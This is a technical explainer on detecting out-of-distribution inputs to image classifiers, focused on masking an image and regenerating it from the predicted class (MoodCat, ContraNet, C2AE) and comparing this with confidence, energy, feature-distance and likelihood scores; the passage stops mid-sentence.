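# Out-of-distribution detection by masking an image and regenerating it from the predicted class

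## What out-of-distribution detection asks of an image classifier

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising pictures that belong to none of those classes, so that the operator can discard the classifier's answer or send the picture to a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the example of a food classifier that receives users' selfies. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) describes a model for certain skin lesions that receives a picture of a different skin condition, or of skin with no lesion. One family of detectors checks the predicted class by hiding or degrading part of the picture, using a generative model to redraw it as that class, and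 comparing the result with the original.

### Why the classifier always returns a label

The usual laboratory example is a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. For any input at all, the network computes ten numbers $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$, called logits, one per class. The softmax function then converts them into ten positive shares that add up to one:

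$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{f_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest share, and people commonly read that share as its confidence. The formula has no option for "none of these", so the classifier assigns a photograph of a teapot to one of the ten classes, just as it does a photograph of a frog. Training doesn't prepare the network for the teapot either, because it relies on what Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, that images seen in use come from the same distribution as the training images.

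A ten-class classifier shown a teapot often favors one class, even though none of them fits. A flat result of about 10% for each class could have served as a "none of these" answer. Part of the reason is the softmax, which depends only on the differences between logits and magnifies them exponentially. If one logit exceeds nine equal rivals by 2, its class gets 45%; if the lead is 5, it gets 94%. A moderate lead can therefore produce near certainty on a picture that resembles none of the classes well. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

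The training objective also contributes, because it rewards features that separate the classifier's classes from one another but not features that separate those classes from everything else. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives the example of a network trained only to tell trucks from cars. It may label a dog "truck" with high confidence if the dog shares features that distinguish trucks from cars. The confidence compares the labels only with one another, so it doesn't measure how likely the image is to belong to any of the classes.

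*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) also gives a geometric argument. Networks built from the common ReLU activation, $\max(0, t)$, divide the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If all the pixel values of an image are multiplied by a growing factor, the scaled image eventually stays in a single region. Each logit then changes at a constant rate as the factor grows. These rates almost always differ between classes, so the lead of the fastest-growing logit increases without limit and its softmax share tends to 100%.

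Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident, then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. The classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images. Photographs can produce a milder version of the same effect. The classifier's confidence averaged 80% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 95% on CIFAR-10's test images.

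An extra "other" class, trained on assorted pictures from outside the known classes, can catch some unfamiliar images but not all. Li and colleagues tried this on a small scale, with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and pictures of cups and skyscrapers as "other". The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but worked badly for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the "other" class. Nobody can collect examples of every kind of image a deployed classifier will be given, so many detectors leave the classifier as it is and add a separate check.

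### In-distribution, out-of-distribution and the kinds of shift

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the classes in the classifier's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a new photograph of a frog is ID and a photograph of a teapot is OOD. This depends on the image's true class, not the classifier's prediction, so a cat that the classifier mistakes for a dog is still ID. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark suite, also defines OOD in terms of probability. Roughly, one distribution is OOD relative to another if some region of the data space holds nearly all of its probability and practically none of the other's. For example, pictures of cars are OOD relative to a dataset of labelled animals.

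*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) describes two independent ways in which new images can differ from the training images. Semantic shift is a change in what the image depicts. A hamster from CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with a hundred other classes, is a semantic shift for the CIFAR-10 classifier because "hamster" is not one of its classes. Covariate shift is a change in style, lighting or image quality with the class unchanged. Examples include a blurred photograph of a car and every image that a driving system trained on daytime scenes receives at night.

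OOD detection usually targets semantic shift alone. The blurred car counts as ID because "automobile" is still the right label and a good classifier should predict it, whereas none of the classifier's labels fits the hamster. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) applies this convention by adding deliberately corrupted CIFAR-10 images to the ID side of its tests, so a detector scores lower if it rejects them. Research on ordinary photographs follows the convention, but there are exceptions elsewhere. Yang and colleagues point to medical imaging, where a hospital may want its model to refuse any image that departs from the training conditions, whether or not it shows a new class.

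OOD images also differ in how closely they resemble the training images. The hamster is near-OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier because it is a small colour photograph of an animal, much like the cats and dogs in the training set. A house number is far-OOD because both its subject and its general appearance have little in common with the training images. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first edition of the benchmark suite, describes near-OOD datasets as having only semantic shift and far-OOD datasets as also having an obvious covariate shift. The covariate shift gives a detector an additional difference to detect.

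The boundary between near-OOD and far-OOD depends on the field and the dataset. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) calls an unseen class from the same dataset near-OOD and a change of imaging modality far-OOD. ImageNet's thousand classes cover so much that almost any image is similar to the training data, so Zhang and colleagues sort the foreign datasets by how hard they are for existing detectors. Saying that a method is good at near-OOD detection on ImageNet therefore means, in part, that it does well on datasets that were hard for earlier methods.

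### The recurring datasets

Researchers can easily build a benchmark by training the classifier on one labelled dataset, which they treat as ID, and taking OOD images from other datasets whose classes are supposed not to overlap with it. Five datasets recur in these benchmarks.

| Dataset | Classes | Image size in pixels | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32 | Animals and vehicles |
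| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32 × 32 | Animals, plants, household objects, vehicles and others |
| SVHN | 10 | 32 × 32 | Digits from photographed house numbers |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 64 × 64 | Reduced images from a subset of ImageNet's classes |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | Varies; often cropped to 224 × 224 | Objects, animals and scenes |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) describes how the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 fall into 20 groups of five. None of these classes shares a name with a CIFAR-10 class. The commonly used version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images.

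Whether a dataset counts as ID or OOD depends on the classifier. With CIFAR-10 as ID, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet as near-OOD, and SVHN, handwritten digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. With CIFAR-100 as ID, CIFAR-10 becomes near-OOD. To keep the ID and OOD classes separate, they removed 1,203 Tiny-ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR. The quality of the test set depends on how well this overlap is removed.

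### Scores, thresholds and two metrics

A detector gives each image $x$ an OOD score $S(x)$. One simple score is one minus the classifier's confidence. If $S(x) \geq \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a chosen threshold, the detector rejects the image as OOD; otherwise it accepts the image and keeps the classifier's label. Raising $\lambda$ makes the detector accept more OOD images, and lowering it makes the detector reject more in-distribution images, so any single error rate depends on the choice of $\lambda$.

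The two standard metrics handle the threshold $\lambda$ differently. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a single threshold. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as $\lambda$ moves over its whole range. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the area equals the probability that the detector scores a random ID image as more in-distribution than a random OOD image. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. FPR@95 sets $\lambda$ so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images, and reports the share of OOD images accepted at that threshold, so lower values are better.

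Both are easy to compute by hand. Suppose detectors A and B score five ID and five OOD images as follows, where a higher score means the detector considers the image more likely to be OOD.

| Detector | Scores of the ID images | Scores of the OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 |
| B | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |

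AUROC is the share of ID-OOD image pairs in which the ID image has the lower score. Five ID and five OOD images make 25 pairs. With detector A, the four lowest ID scores are below all five OOD scores, which gives 20 correct pairs. The ID image at 0.70 scores below only the OOD images at 0.80 and 0.90, which adds 2 more, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 88%. With detector B, the only errors come from the OOD image at 0.25, which scores below three of the ID images. Three pairs are therefore wrong, and the AUROC is again 88%.

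FPR@95 requires a detector to accept at least 95% of the ID images, which here means all five. Detector A needs a threshold just above 0.70 to accept its one outlying ID image. It then also accepts the OOD images at 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, so its FPR@95 is 3 in 5, or 60%. Detector B needs a threshold just above 0.50, which accepts only the OOD image at 0.25, so its FPR@95 is 20%.

A detector can therefore have a good AUROC but a poor FPR@95. AUROC averages over all pairs, and detector A's straggler is ranked wrongly in only three of them. FPR@95 depends on the highest-scoring few per cent of ID images, because the threshold has to be above nearly all ID scores. A few odd ID images (badly lit or oddly cropped, say) are enough to push the threshold deep into the range of OOD scores, even if the detector ranks everything else correctly.

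Published FPR@95 figures are also hard to compare because papers disagree about which class is "positive". Li and colleagues treat ID images as positive, as in the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive, so their threshold catches 95% of OOD images and the metric is the percentage of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD. On the invented scores, this second definition reverses the ranking, giving detector A 20% and detector B 60%. AUROC stays at 88% for both because it counts the same pairs under either definition. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that this disagreement had led papers to report different metrics under the name FPR@95.

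They also object on practical grounds that a benchmark that sets the threshold from the OOD images can choose a new one for each OOD dataset, whereas a deployed system has one threshold for everything it will meet. With ID as the positive class, the threshold depends only on the ID scores, so an operator can fix it before seeing any OOD images. Even then, neither metric measures how wide the gap is between the ID and OOD scores. Two detectors can both reach an AUROC of 100% even if one has a wide range of workable thresholds and the other has a very narrow one.

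### Three kinds of generative model

A classifier assigns a label to an image. Generative models produce images after training on many examples. Three designs of generative model matter for detectors that redraw their input.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a Gaussian distribution over short lists of numbers, and the decoder turns a list drawn from that distribution back into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstructions of the image. It also penalises differences between the encoder's distributions and a standard Gaussian, so that lists drawn from the standard Gaussian should also decode into plausible images.

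A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator makes images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Each trains on the other's failures, and training succeeds when the generator's images become hard to distinguish from photographs. Yang, Gao and Xu's *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Semantic Mismatch under Masking*, which introduced the detector MoodCat, combines a VAE-style encoder with a GAN-style discriminator that sharpens the decoder's images.

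A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training takes a clean image $x_0$ and blends it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

The coefficient $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the step number $t$ rises, so the image fades into noise. A network learns to estimate the noise $\epsilon$ from $x_t$. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of many steps. It can also start from a partly noised photograph, so that the result keeps some of the original. *DiffGuard* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses diffusion models for its detector partly because they are easier to train than GANs conditioned on both an image and a label.

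Conditioning on a label means giving the generator a class name or code as an extra input, so that it generates images of that class rather than any kind of image in its training data. The model learns $p(x \mid y)$, the distribution of images $x$ given a label $y$, instead of $p(x)$. During training, each image comes with its true label, and the network learns what images of each class look like. In MoodCat's decoder, the label sets the normalisation applied inside the network's layers. In a diffusion model, the label can be an input to the network that estimates the noise, or a classifier can use it to steer each denoising step. After training, the label can come from any source, including a classifier's wrong prediction, such as "cat" for an image of a hamster.

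## The test step by step: mask, regenerate from the predicted label, compare

Detectors that redraw an image from its predicted label began as a defence against adversarial examples, which are ordinary images that an attacker has altered slightly, often invisibly to people, to make a classifier return a wrong label. For example, the classifier may return "1" for a picture of a 6. If a generative model then redraws the picture as a 1, the result looks different from the input, and the difference reveals the attack. An OOD image causes a similar mismatch between image and label without any attacker, because every label the classifier can return is wrong for it.

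### Rebuilding an image from its winning class

Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, built a detector of this kind from a capsule network, which groups neurons into capsules that each output a list of numbers instead of a single one. The last layer has one capsule per class. Its output indicates whether the class is present and describes how this particular example looks, through numbers called pose parameters. Earlier capsule networks included a small network that rebuilt the input from the correct class's pose parameters, because this improved classification. Frosst and colleagues reused that network for detection. They set the pose parameters of every class except the predicted one to zero, rebuilt the image from the remaining parameters, and measured its distance from the input. When an attack made the classifier label a 6 and a 9 as "1", the rebuilt images looked more like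 1s than the inputs did.

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, developed the method further. Their detector flags an image $x$ if

$$\lVert r(v_{f(x)}) - x \rVert_2 > \theta$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted class, $v_{f(x)}$ its pose parameters and $r$ the rebuilding network. Both papers set $\theta$ at the 95th percentile of the distances for genuine validation images, so the detector wrongly flags 5% of those.

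Fewer attacks escape detection when the image is rebuilt from only the predicted class's neurons. Qin and colleagues adapted the method to an ordinary convolutional network by dividing its last hidden layer into one group of neurons per class, and compared this with a version that rebuilt the image from the whole layer. They tested both on handwritten digits with the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong method, which they used to try to make the network give a chosen wrong label. Without class selection, 47% of the attacks changed the label and escaped detection, compared with 8% with class selection and 2% for the capsule network.

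Qin and colleagues also presented the method as a general OOD detector, based on tests with corrupted digits. The capsule network misclassified 84% of digits behind artificial fog, and the detector caught nearly all of those errors. But fog doesn't change a digit's class, so this tests for covariate shift rather than unknown classes. The method also rebuilds the entire picture from a description of one object, which works for a digit on a plain background but makes little sense for a photograph in which the object fills only part of the frame.

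### Unknown classes and a separate generator

Oza and Patel (2019), in *C2AE*, applied class-conditional rebuilding to images of unknown classes. They trained an encoder and a classifier in the usual way, froze both, and then trained a decoder to rebuild images from the encoder's output $z$ and a label. The label enters as a vector $l$ with $+1$ in its own position and $-1$ everywhere else. Two small networks convert this vector into a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$, which modify $z$ entry by entry:

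$$z_l = \gamma(l) \odot z + \beta(l)$$

The training loss rewards the decoder for reproducing the image when the label is correct and for producing a training image from another class when the label is wrong. The decoder therefore learns to reconstruct the image poorly whenever the label doesn't match it.

At test time, C2AE reconstructs the image once for each of the $k$ labels and keeps the smallest error. If that error is below a threshold, it accepts the image and returns the classifier's label. C2AE doesn't check whether that label is the one that gave the smallest error. If the classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, the image can pass because it reconstructs well as a cat, and C2AE will still return "dog". The computation also grows with the number of classes, since each image needs $k$ runs of the decoder.

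It is unclear how well C2AE works on small photographs. Oza and Patel randomly split CIFAR-10 into six known and four unknown classes and reported an average AUROC of 89.5%, compared with 67.7% for softmax confidence. In the MoodCat paper, Yang and colleagues list only 71.1% for C2AE, also with six known and four unknown classes, a figure they took from a later paper by another group.

MoodCat's direct predecessor came from work on adversarial examples. *MixDefense* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) combined a noise detector for large perturbations with another detector, ContraNet, for small ones. ContraNet has a separate generator that takes the image and the classifier's predicted label but nothing else from the classifier, whereas the capsule detectors and C2AE rebuild images from the classifier's internal features.

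ContraNet gives its generator the label and an encoder's summary of the input, so that the generator reproduces the input when the label fits. An ordinary conditional GAN starts from a random vector instead of this summary. For a photograph of a red bird in flight labeled "bird", it might generate a yellow bird standing in a tree, and the comparison would fail even though the label was right.

### What MoodCat changed for OOD inputs

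An adversarial example still shows one of the known classes but gets the wrong label, so developers can imitate it by pairing a training image with a wrong label. An OOD image is harder to imitate because it shows something absent from the training data. For MoodCat, Yang and colleagues therefore kept ContraNet's general design but changed three parts of it.

The first change is a mask that hides a random part of the image before MoodCat's encoder processes it. A complete picture of a car contains a lot of information that conflicts with the label "stop", which can spoil the synthesis. Masking removes some of that information and leaves a region that the generator has to fill using the label. Yang and colleagues also expect the mask to improve the synthesis of ID images, because an encoder that can't rely on any one region has to summarise the picture as a whole.

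The second change is a discriminator that evaluates each pixel as well as the whole image. The third is a new scorer that compares the input with the synthesized image by combining a trained classifier of image pairs with the perceptual distances LPIPS and DISTS.

### A stop sign and a car

MoodCat's test has four steps:

$$x_m = M(x), \qquad y = C(x), \qquad x' = G(x_m, y), \qquad s = S(x, x', y)$$

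$M$ applies the random mask, $C$ is the protected classifier, $G$ is the conditional generator and $S$ is the scorer. The classifier receives the complete image $x$, so the mask cannot change the predicted label. The scorer compares the synthesized image $x'$ with the complete image too, so differences in the masked region affect its score.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the method with two inputs to a traffic-sign classifier. The first is a stop sign that the classifier correctly labels "stop". If the mask covers the middle of the sign, including most of the lettering, the encoder can still use the red surface and part of the outline. The generator can combine this information with the label to draw a stop sign of about the right colour, size and position. The generated image closely matches the input, so the detector accepts the input and the operator can use the label.

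The second input is a car, which is OOD for this classifier but also gets the label "stop". The mask hides part of the car, and the encoder passes the colours and textures of the rest to the generator, which combines them with the label "stop" and produces an image closer to a stop sign than to a car. This image differs strongly from the input, especially in the hidden region, so the detector rejects the input.

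The same procedure can reject an ID image that the classifier has mislabelled. If the classifier calls a cat a dog, the generator redraws the cat as a dog, which produces a mismatch. An operator would probably welcome this rejection because the label was wrong, but an OOD benchmark counts it as an error because the cat is still ID. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2022) counted the rejection of a misclassified clean image as a success when they tested ContraNet in *What You See is Not What the Network Infers*. Figures from adversarial-example research and OOD research are therefore not directly comparable, even for very similar detectors.

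### The encoder: a short summary of the visible part

The traffic signs are only an illustration. MoodCat's experiments use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose small images each consist of 3,072 numbers, three colour values per pixel. According to the appendix by Yang and colleagues, the encoder reduces these to a latent vector $z$ of 128 numbers, 24 times fewer. It consists of four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, which output a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each of the 128 positions. During training, the latent vector is a random draw around the mean:

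$$z = \mu(x_m) + \sigma(x_m) \odot \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The VAE's penalty for departing from a standard Gaussian is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. With a separate spread for each position, it equals

$$L_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{128} \left( \sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2 \right)$$

If a position has $\mu_i = 0$ and $\sigma_i = 1$ for every image, it carries no information about the input and the penalty is zero. If it has $\mu_i = 2$ and $\sigma_i = 0.5$ for some image, it carries fairly precise information about that image, and the penalty is about 2.3. Training therefore penalizes each piece of information in the latent vector.

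This matters for the test because the encoder does not receive the label. The encoder is meant to capture low-level features of the picture, such as colours and textures, while the label is supposed to determine what the picture shows. The decoder receives the label separately and without any penalty, so storing the class in the latent vector as well would increase the penalty and add little. The penalty therefore makes the encoder less likely to store the class but does not prevent it, and the shapes and colours in the latent vector can still reveal a good deal about the class.

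### The decoder: how the label sets the content

The decoder uses the architecture of BigGAN, a GAN that generates images of a chosen class, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. The label influences the decoder through class-conditional batch normalisation. *Modulating early visual processing by language* (De Vries, Strub and colleagues, 2017) introduced conditional batch normalisation for answering questions about photographs, using the wording of the question to adjust the image network. MoodCat uses the class label instead of a question.

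A convolutional layer outputs a set of feature maps, which are grids showing how strongly some pattern is present at each position. Ordinary batch normalisation subtracts each map's average value and divides by its typical variation, both estimated over many training images. It then multiplies the result by a learned scale and adds a learned shift, which are the same for every image. The conditional version lets the scale and shift depend on the label:

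$$F'_c = \gamma_c(y)\, \frac{F_c - m_c}{\sqrt{v_c + \delta}} + \beta_c(y)$$

Here $F_c$ is feature map number $c$, $m_c$ and $v_c$ are its mean and variance, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a map has the normalised value 1.5 at some position and the shift is zero. A scale of 2 changes the value to 3 and strengthens the pattern. A scale of 0 changes it to 0 and removes the pattern from the whole image. A scale of −1 changes it to −1.5 and reverses the pattern.

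The label "stop" can strengthen the maps that later layers use to draw red surfaces and white letters, and remove the maps they use for wheels. Even if a car's latent vector activates the wheel maps, a scale of zero removes them. Yang and colleagues use the same mechanism in ContraNet. They chose it over adding the label to the generator's input because it carries the label's influence into the deeper layers.

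The label applies one scale and one shift to an entire map, and these are the same for every image with that label. Details that differ between those images, such as whether a car is blue or stands on the left of the picture, have to come from the latent vector. A good synthesis of an ID image needs both the label and the latent vector. Without the latent vector, the decoder would draw a typical car, and the detector would reject most real cars.

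### Training the generator

In each training step, the generator receives a masked training image $x_m$ and its true label $y$, and produces a synthesis $x'$. The loss compares the synthesis with the original image before masking, so the generator has to learn to fill in what the mask has hidden. Apart from the KL penalty, the loss is

$$L_G = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log D(x', y) + \sum_{i=1}^{1024} \log D_i(x')\right] + \ell_1(x, x') + \ell_2(x, x') + L_{\mathrm{SSIM}}(x, x')$$

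The last three terms measure how much the synthesis differs from the original. The $\ell_1$ term uses absolute differences between pixel values. The $\ell_2$ term uses squared differences, so it penalises a few large errors more than many small ones. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small neighbourhoods. It rises as two images become more alike, so the loss has to use a reversed version, written here as $L_{\mathrm{SSIM}}$.

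These terms alone would tend to produce blurred images, because if the hidden region could contain either a dark or a light object, a grey average of the two gives the lowest squared error. The adversarial loss, in square brackets, counteracts this by penalising images that the discriminator classifies as artificial.

MoodCat's discriminator is a U-net, a network that first shrinks an image to a compact representation and then expands it back to full size. The shrinking half outputs $D(x', y)$, the estimated probability that the image as a whole is real given its label. The expanding half outputs a separate estimate $D_i$ for each of the 1,024 pixels. A pixel adds about 0.1 to the loss if the discriminator gives it a 90% chance of being real, and 2.3 if the chance is 10%. An implausible patch therefore raises the loss even if the rest of the picture is convincing. The pixel estimates also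 show where the patch is, which helps train the generator to join invented content to visible content without an obvious seam.

The discriminator also receives the true label, so it can penalise a realistic picture of the wrong class. This discourages the generator from ignoring the label, which Yang and colleagues give in *MixDefense* as one reason for using a conditional discriminator. At test time, the generator produces the image without the discriminator.

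MoodCat is trained with true labels and uses the protected classifier's predicted labels only at test time. Because the classifier isn't involved in training the generator, one generator can work with any classifier that has the same list of classes. MoodCat needs only the predicted label and doesn't change the classifier's architecture or weights, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

The combined system can still lose correct answers, because the detector rejects some ID images. In the ContraNet tests, for example, the classifier alone was right on 95.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images. With a detector threshold that rejected about 5% of clean images, the combined accuracy was 92.0%, even counting rejections of misclassified images as correct.

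### The assumption behind the test

The test works only if the generator follows the label when the label and the visible pixels conflict. If it follows the pixels instead, it will complete the car as a car despite the label "stop", the regenerated image will match the input, and the detector will accept an OOD image. But a generator that relies too heavily on the label will redraw every stop sign as the same typical one, and the detector will reject real stop signs.

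MoodCat's generator never meets such a conflict in training, because each masked image comes with its true label. Suppose the visible part of every training image were enough to identify its class. The label would then add no information:

$$p(x \mid x_m, y) = p(x \mid x_m)$$

A generator that ignored the label could reach the same loss as one that used it, and nothing in the training data would favour using the label. The design increases the label's influence by masking some of the evidence about the class, discarding more of it through the small latent vector, and giving the label direct control over the feature maps through the normalisation layers. The generator is therefore likely to follow the label when it conflicts with the image, but the loss does not require this.

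Other detectors in this family train for the conflict directly. C2AE's decoder learns to produce a different image under a wrong label. The 2022 version of ContraNet adds a second discriminator, which learns to tell from the difference between an image and its synthesis whether the label was right or wrong. Yang and colleagues then fine-tune the generator using syntheses under both right and wrong labels. MoodCat uses wrong labels only to train its scorer, after the generator is finished. If the generator follows the pixels instead of the label, training the scorer cannot make up for it, because syntheses under right and wrong labels would look much the same and the scorer would have little to learn from.

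It is hard to say how much the wrong-label training helps. Oza and Patel compared C2AE with a simpler version whose decoder had no such training, using photographs of faces. As they added more unknown people to the test, the simpler version quickly got worse, while C2AE stayed fairly stable. But the simpler version also lacked label conditioning and used a different rule for setting the threshold, so the wrong-label training may not explain the whole difference.

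Published pictures show that a generator can follow a label that conflicts with the image. ContraNet redraws one traffic sign as a stop sign, a yield sign or a speed limit, depending on the label it receives. Traffic signs are an easy case because they have simple shapes, usually fill the frame and vary little within a class. The signs in these pictures were also ID images with deliberately wrong labels. MoodCat's pictures are closer to the intended use because they show house numbers, textures, scenes and CIFAR-100 objects redrawn as automobiles or frogs. A few selected examples cannot establish how often this works.

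The test will miss some OOD images even if the generator always follows the label, because the predicted class may look much like the input. In one MoodCat failure that Yang and colleagues show, the classifier labelled a picture of cattle "horse". The visible legs and tail suited a horse well enough that the synthesis resembled the input, so the detector accepted the picture as in-distribution.

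## How the test differs from confidence, likelihood and plain reconstruction scores

Regenerating an image to get a single OOD score takes a lot of computation. Simpler scores come directly from the classifier, or from a generative model that isn't given a label.

| Score | Formula for $S(x)$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | $1 - \max_k p_k$ | How strongly does the classifier prefer one class to the others? |
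| Energy | $-\log \sum_k e^{f_k}$ | How strongly do the logits support any class? |
| Mahalanobis distance | $\min_c\, (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$ | How far are the image's features from the nearest class average? |
| Nearest neighbours | $\lVert z - z_{(n)} \rVert_2$ | How far are they from the features of similar training images? |
| Likelihood | $-\log p(x)$ | How improbable are these pixels? |
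| Reconstruction error | $\lVert x - R(x) \rVert_2^2$ | How badly does a model of the ID images redraw this one? |
| Masked regeneration | $d(x, G(M(x), C(x)))$ | How much does the image change when redrawn as the predicted class? |

$z$ is the feature vector, the list of numbers from which the classifier's last layer computes the logits. $z_{(n)}$ is the $n$-th closest training feature vector to $z$, $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary around those averages. $R$ is a model that reproduces its input, and $d$ is a distance between images.

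### Confidence and energy

The softmax score and the energy use the same logits, but the energy reflects their overall size, while the softmax depends only on the differences between them. In the earlier example, one logit is 5 higher than nine equal ones, which gives it a softmax share of 94%. If the nine are at 0, the energy is about −5.06. Adding 5 to all ten logits leaves the softmax at 94% but lowers the energy to −10.06. If an unfamiliar image produces only weak logits, its energy can therefore be high enough to suggest that it is out-of-distribution, even when one logit is well above the rest.

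Both scores still depend on features learned to tell the known classes apart, so the dog labelled "truck" remains a problem. Li and colleagues also point out the opposite error, which is rejecting an ambiguous ID image. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier has low confidence on a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog, so a confidence score may reject the image. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the maximum softmax probability as highly competitive with more elaborate scores.

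### Distance from the training features

Feature distances can flag an image even when the classifier labels it confidently, because its features may still be unlike those of any training image. But the score fails if an unknown class shares its features with a known one. Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tested it on dogs. Dog and cat features overlapped so much that the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 53.7%. Confidence and energy scores can't solve this problem, because they use logits that the last layer computes from the same features.

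Li and colleagues also measured how much of the error came from the features themselves, using four ImageNet classifiers. They trained a linear classifier on each model's ID and OOD features, although ordinary detectors are trained without OOD examples. Even these linear classifiers could not cleanly separate the harder OOD datasets from the ID data. Some of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. When they restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the feature directions that worked best for a given OOD dataset, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The directions that helped with one dataset made detection worse on others, so an operator would need to know in advance what kind of OOD image to expect.

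### Likelihood and the house-number problem

Some generative models estimate a probability density $p(x)$ for every possible image. Training raises the density of the training images, and the total has to stay at one, so one would expect OOD images to get low values. A normalizing flow computes the density exactly. It uses a reversible network $g$ to turn an image into a list of numbers of the same length, and training makes these lists resemble standard Gaussian noise:

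$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(g(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial g}{\partial x} \right|$$

The first term is the Gaussian density of the transformed image. The second corrects for how much the network stretches or compresses the space around that image.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs and found that it assigned a higher likelihood to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images. The paper reports likelihood in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a more likely image. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46, SVHN images 2.39, and images of a single flat colour 0.59. An image has 3,072 values, so the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is about 3,300 bits per image. A VAE and PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image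 one pixel at a time, also gave SVHN the higher likelihood. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference.

Likelihood scores from diffusion models can also fail to separate in-distribution (ID) images from OOD ones. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) report likelihood baselines from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 18.0% against SVHN and 52.0% against CIFAR-100. With SVHN as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the same kind of score reached 97.4%.

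An AUROC of 18% is well below chance, so the score does distinguish the two datasets but ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing its sign would raise the AUROC against SVHN to 82% but lower the AUROC for the opposite pair from 97.4% to 2.6%, so the operator would again need to know beforehand what the OOD images look like.

These baselines also vary with the implementation. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) lists 54.5% against SVHN and 55.8% against CIFAR-100 for diffusion-model likelihood, also with CIFAR-10 as ID. These scores don't show the reversal, but they are only slightly better than guessing.

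### Why simple images get high likelihoods

A toy model reproduces the reversal. Suppose every pixel value in the ID images follows a standard Gaussian, and the model has learned this perfectly. The OOD images have the same average but only a quarter of the variance. If $s^2$ is the variance of the images being scored, the average log density per pixel value is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2} \ln 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2} s^2$$

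The average log-likelihood is 0.375 higher for the OOD images because their values stay closer to the peak of the Gaussian. Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar relation between two real datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which has roughly the same average pixel values but a smaller variance. They could also raise an image's likelihood by moving its pixel values towards grey.

A better generative model wouldn't necessarily help. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from a general identity for ID data $P$, OOD data $Q$ and a model $p_\theta$:

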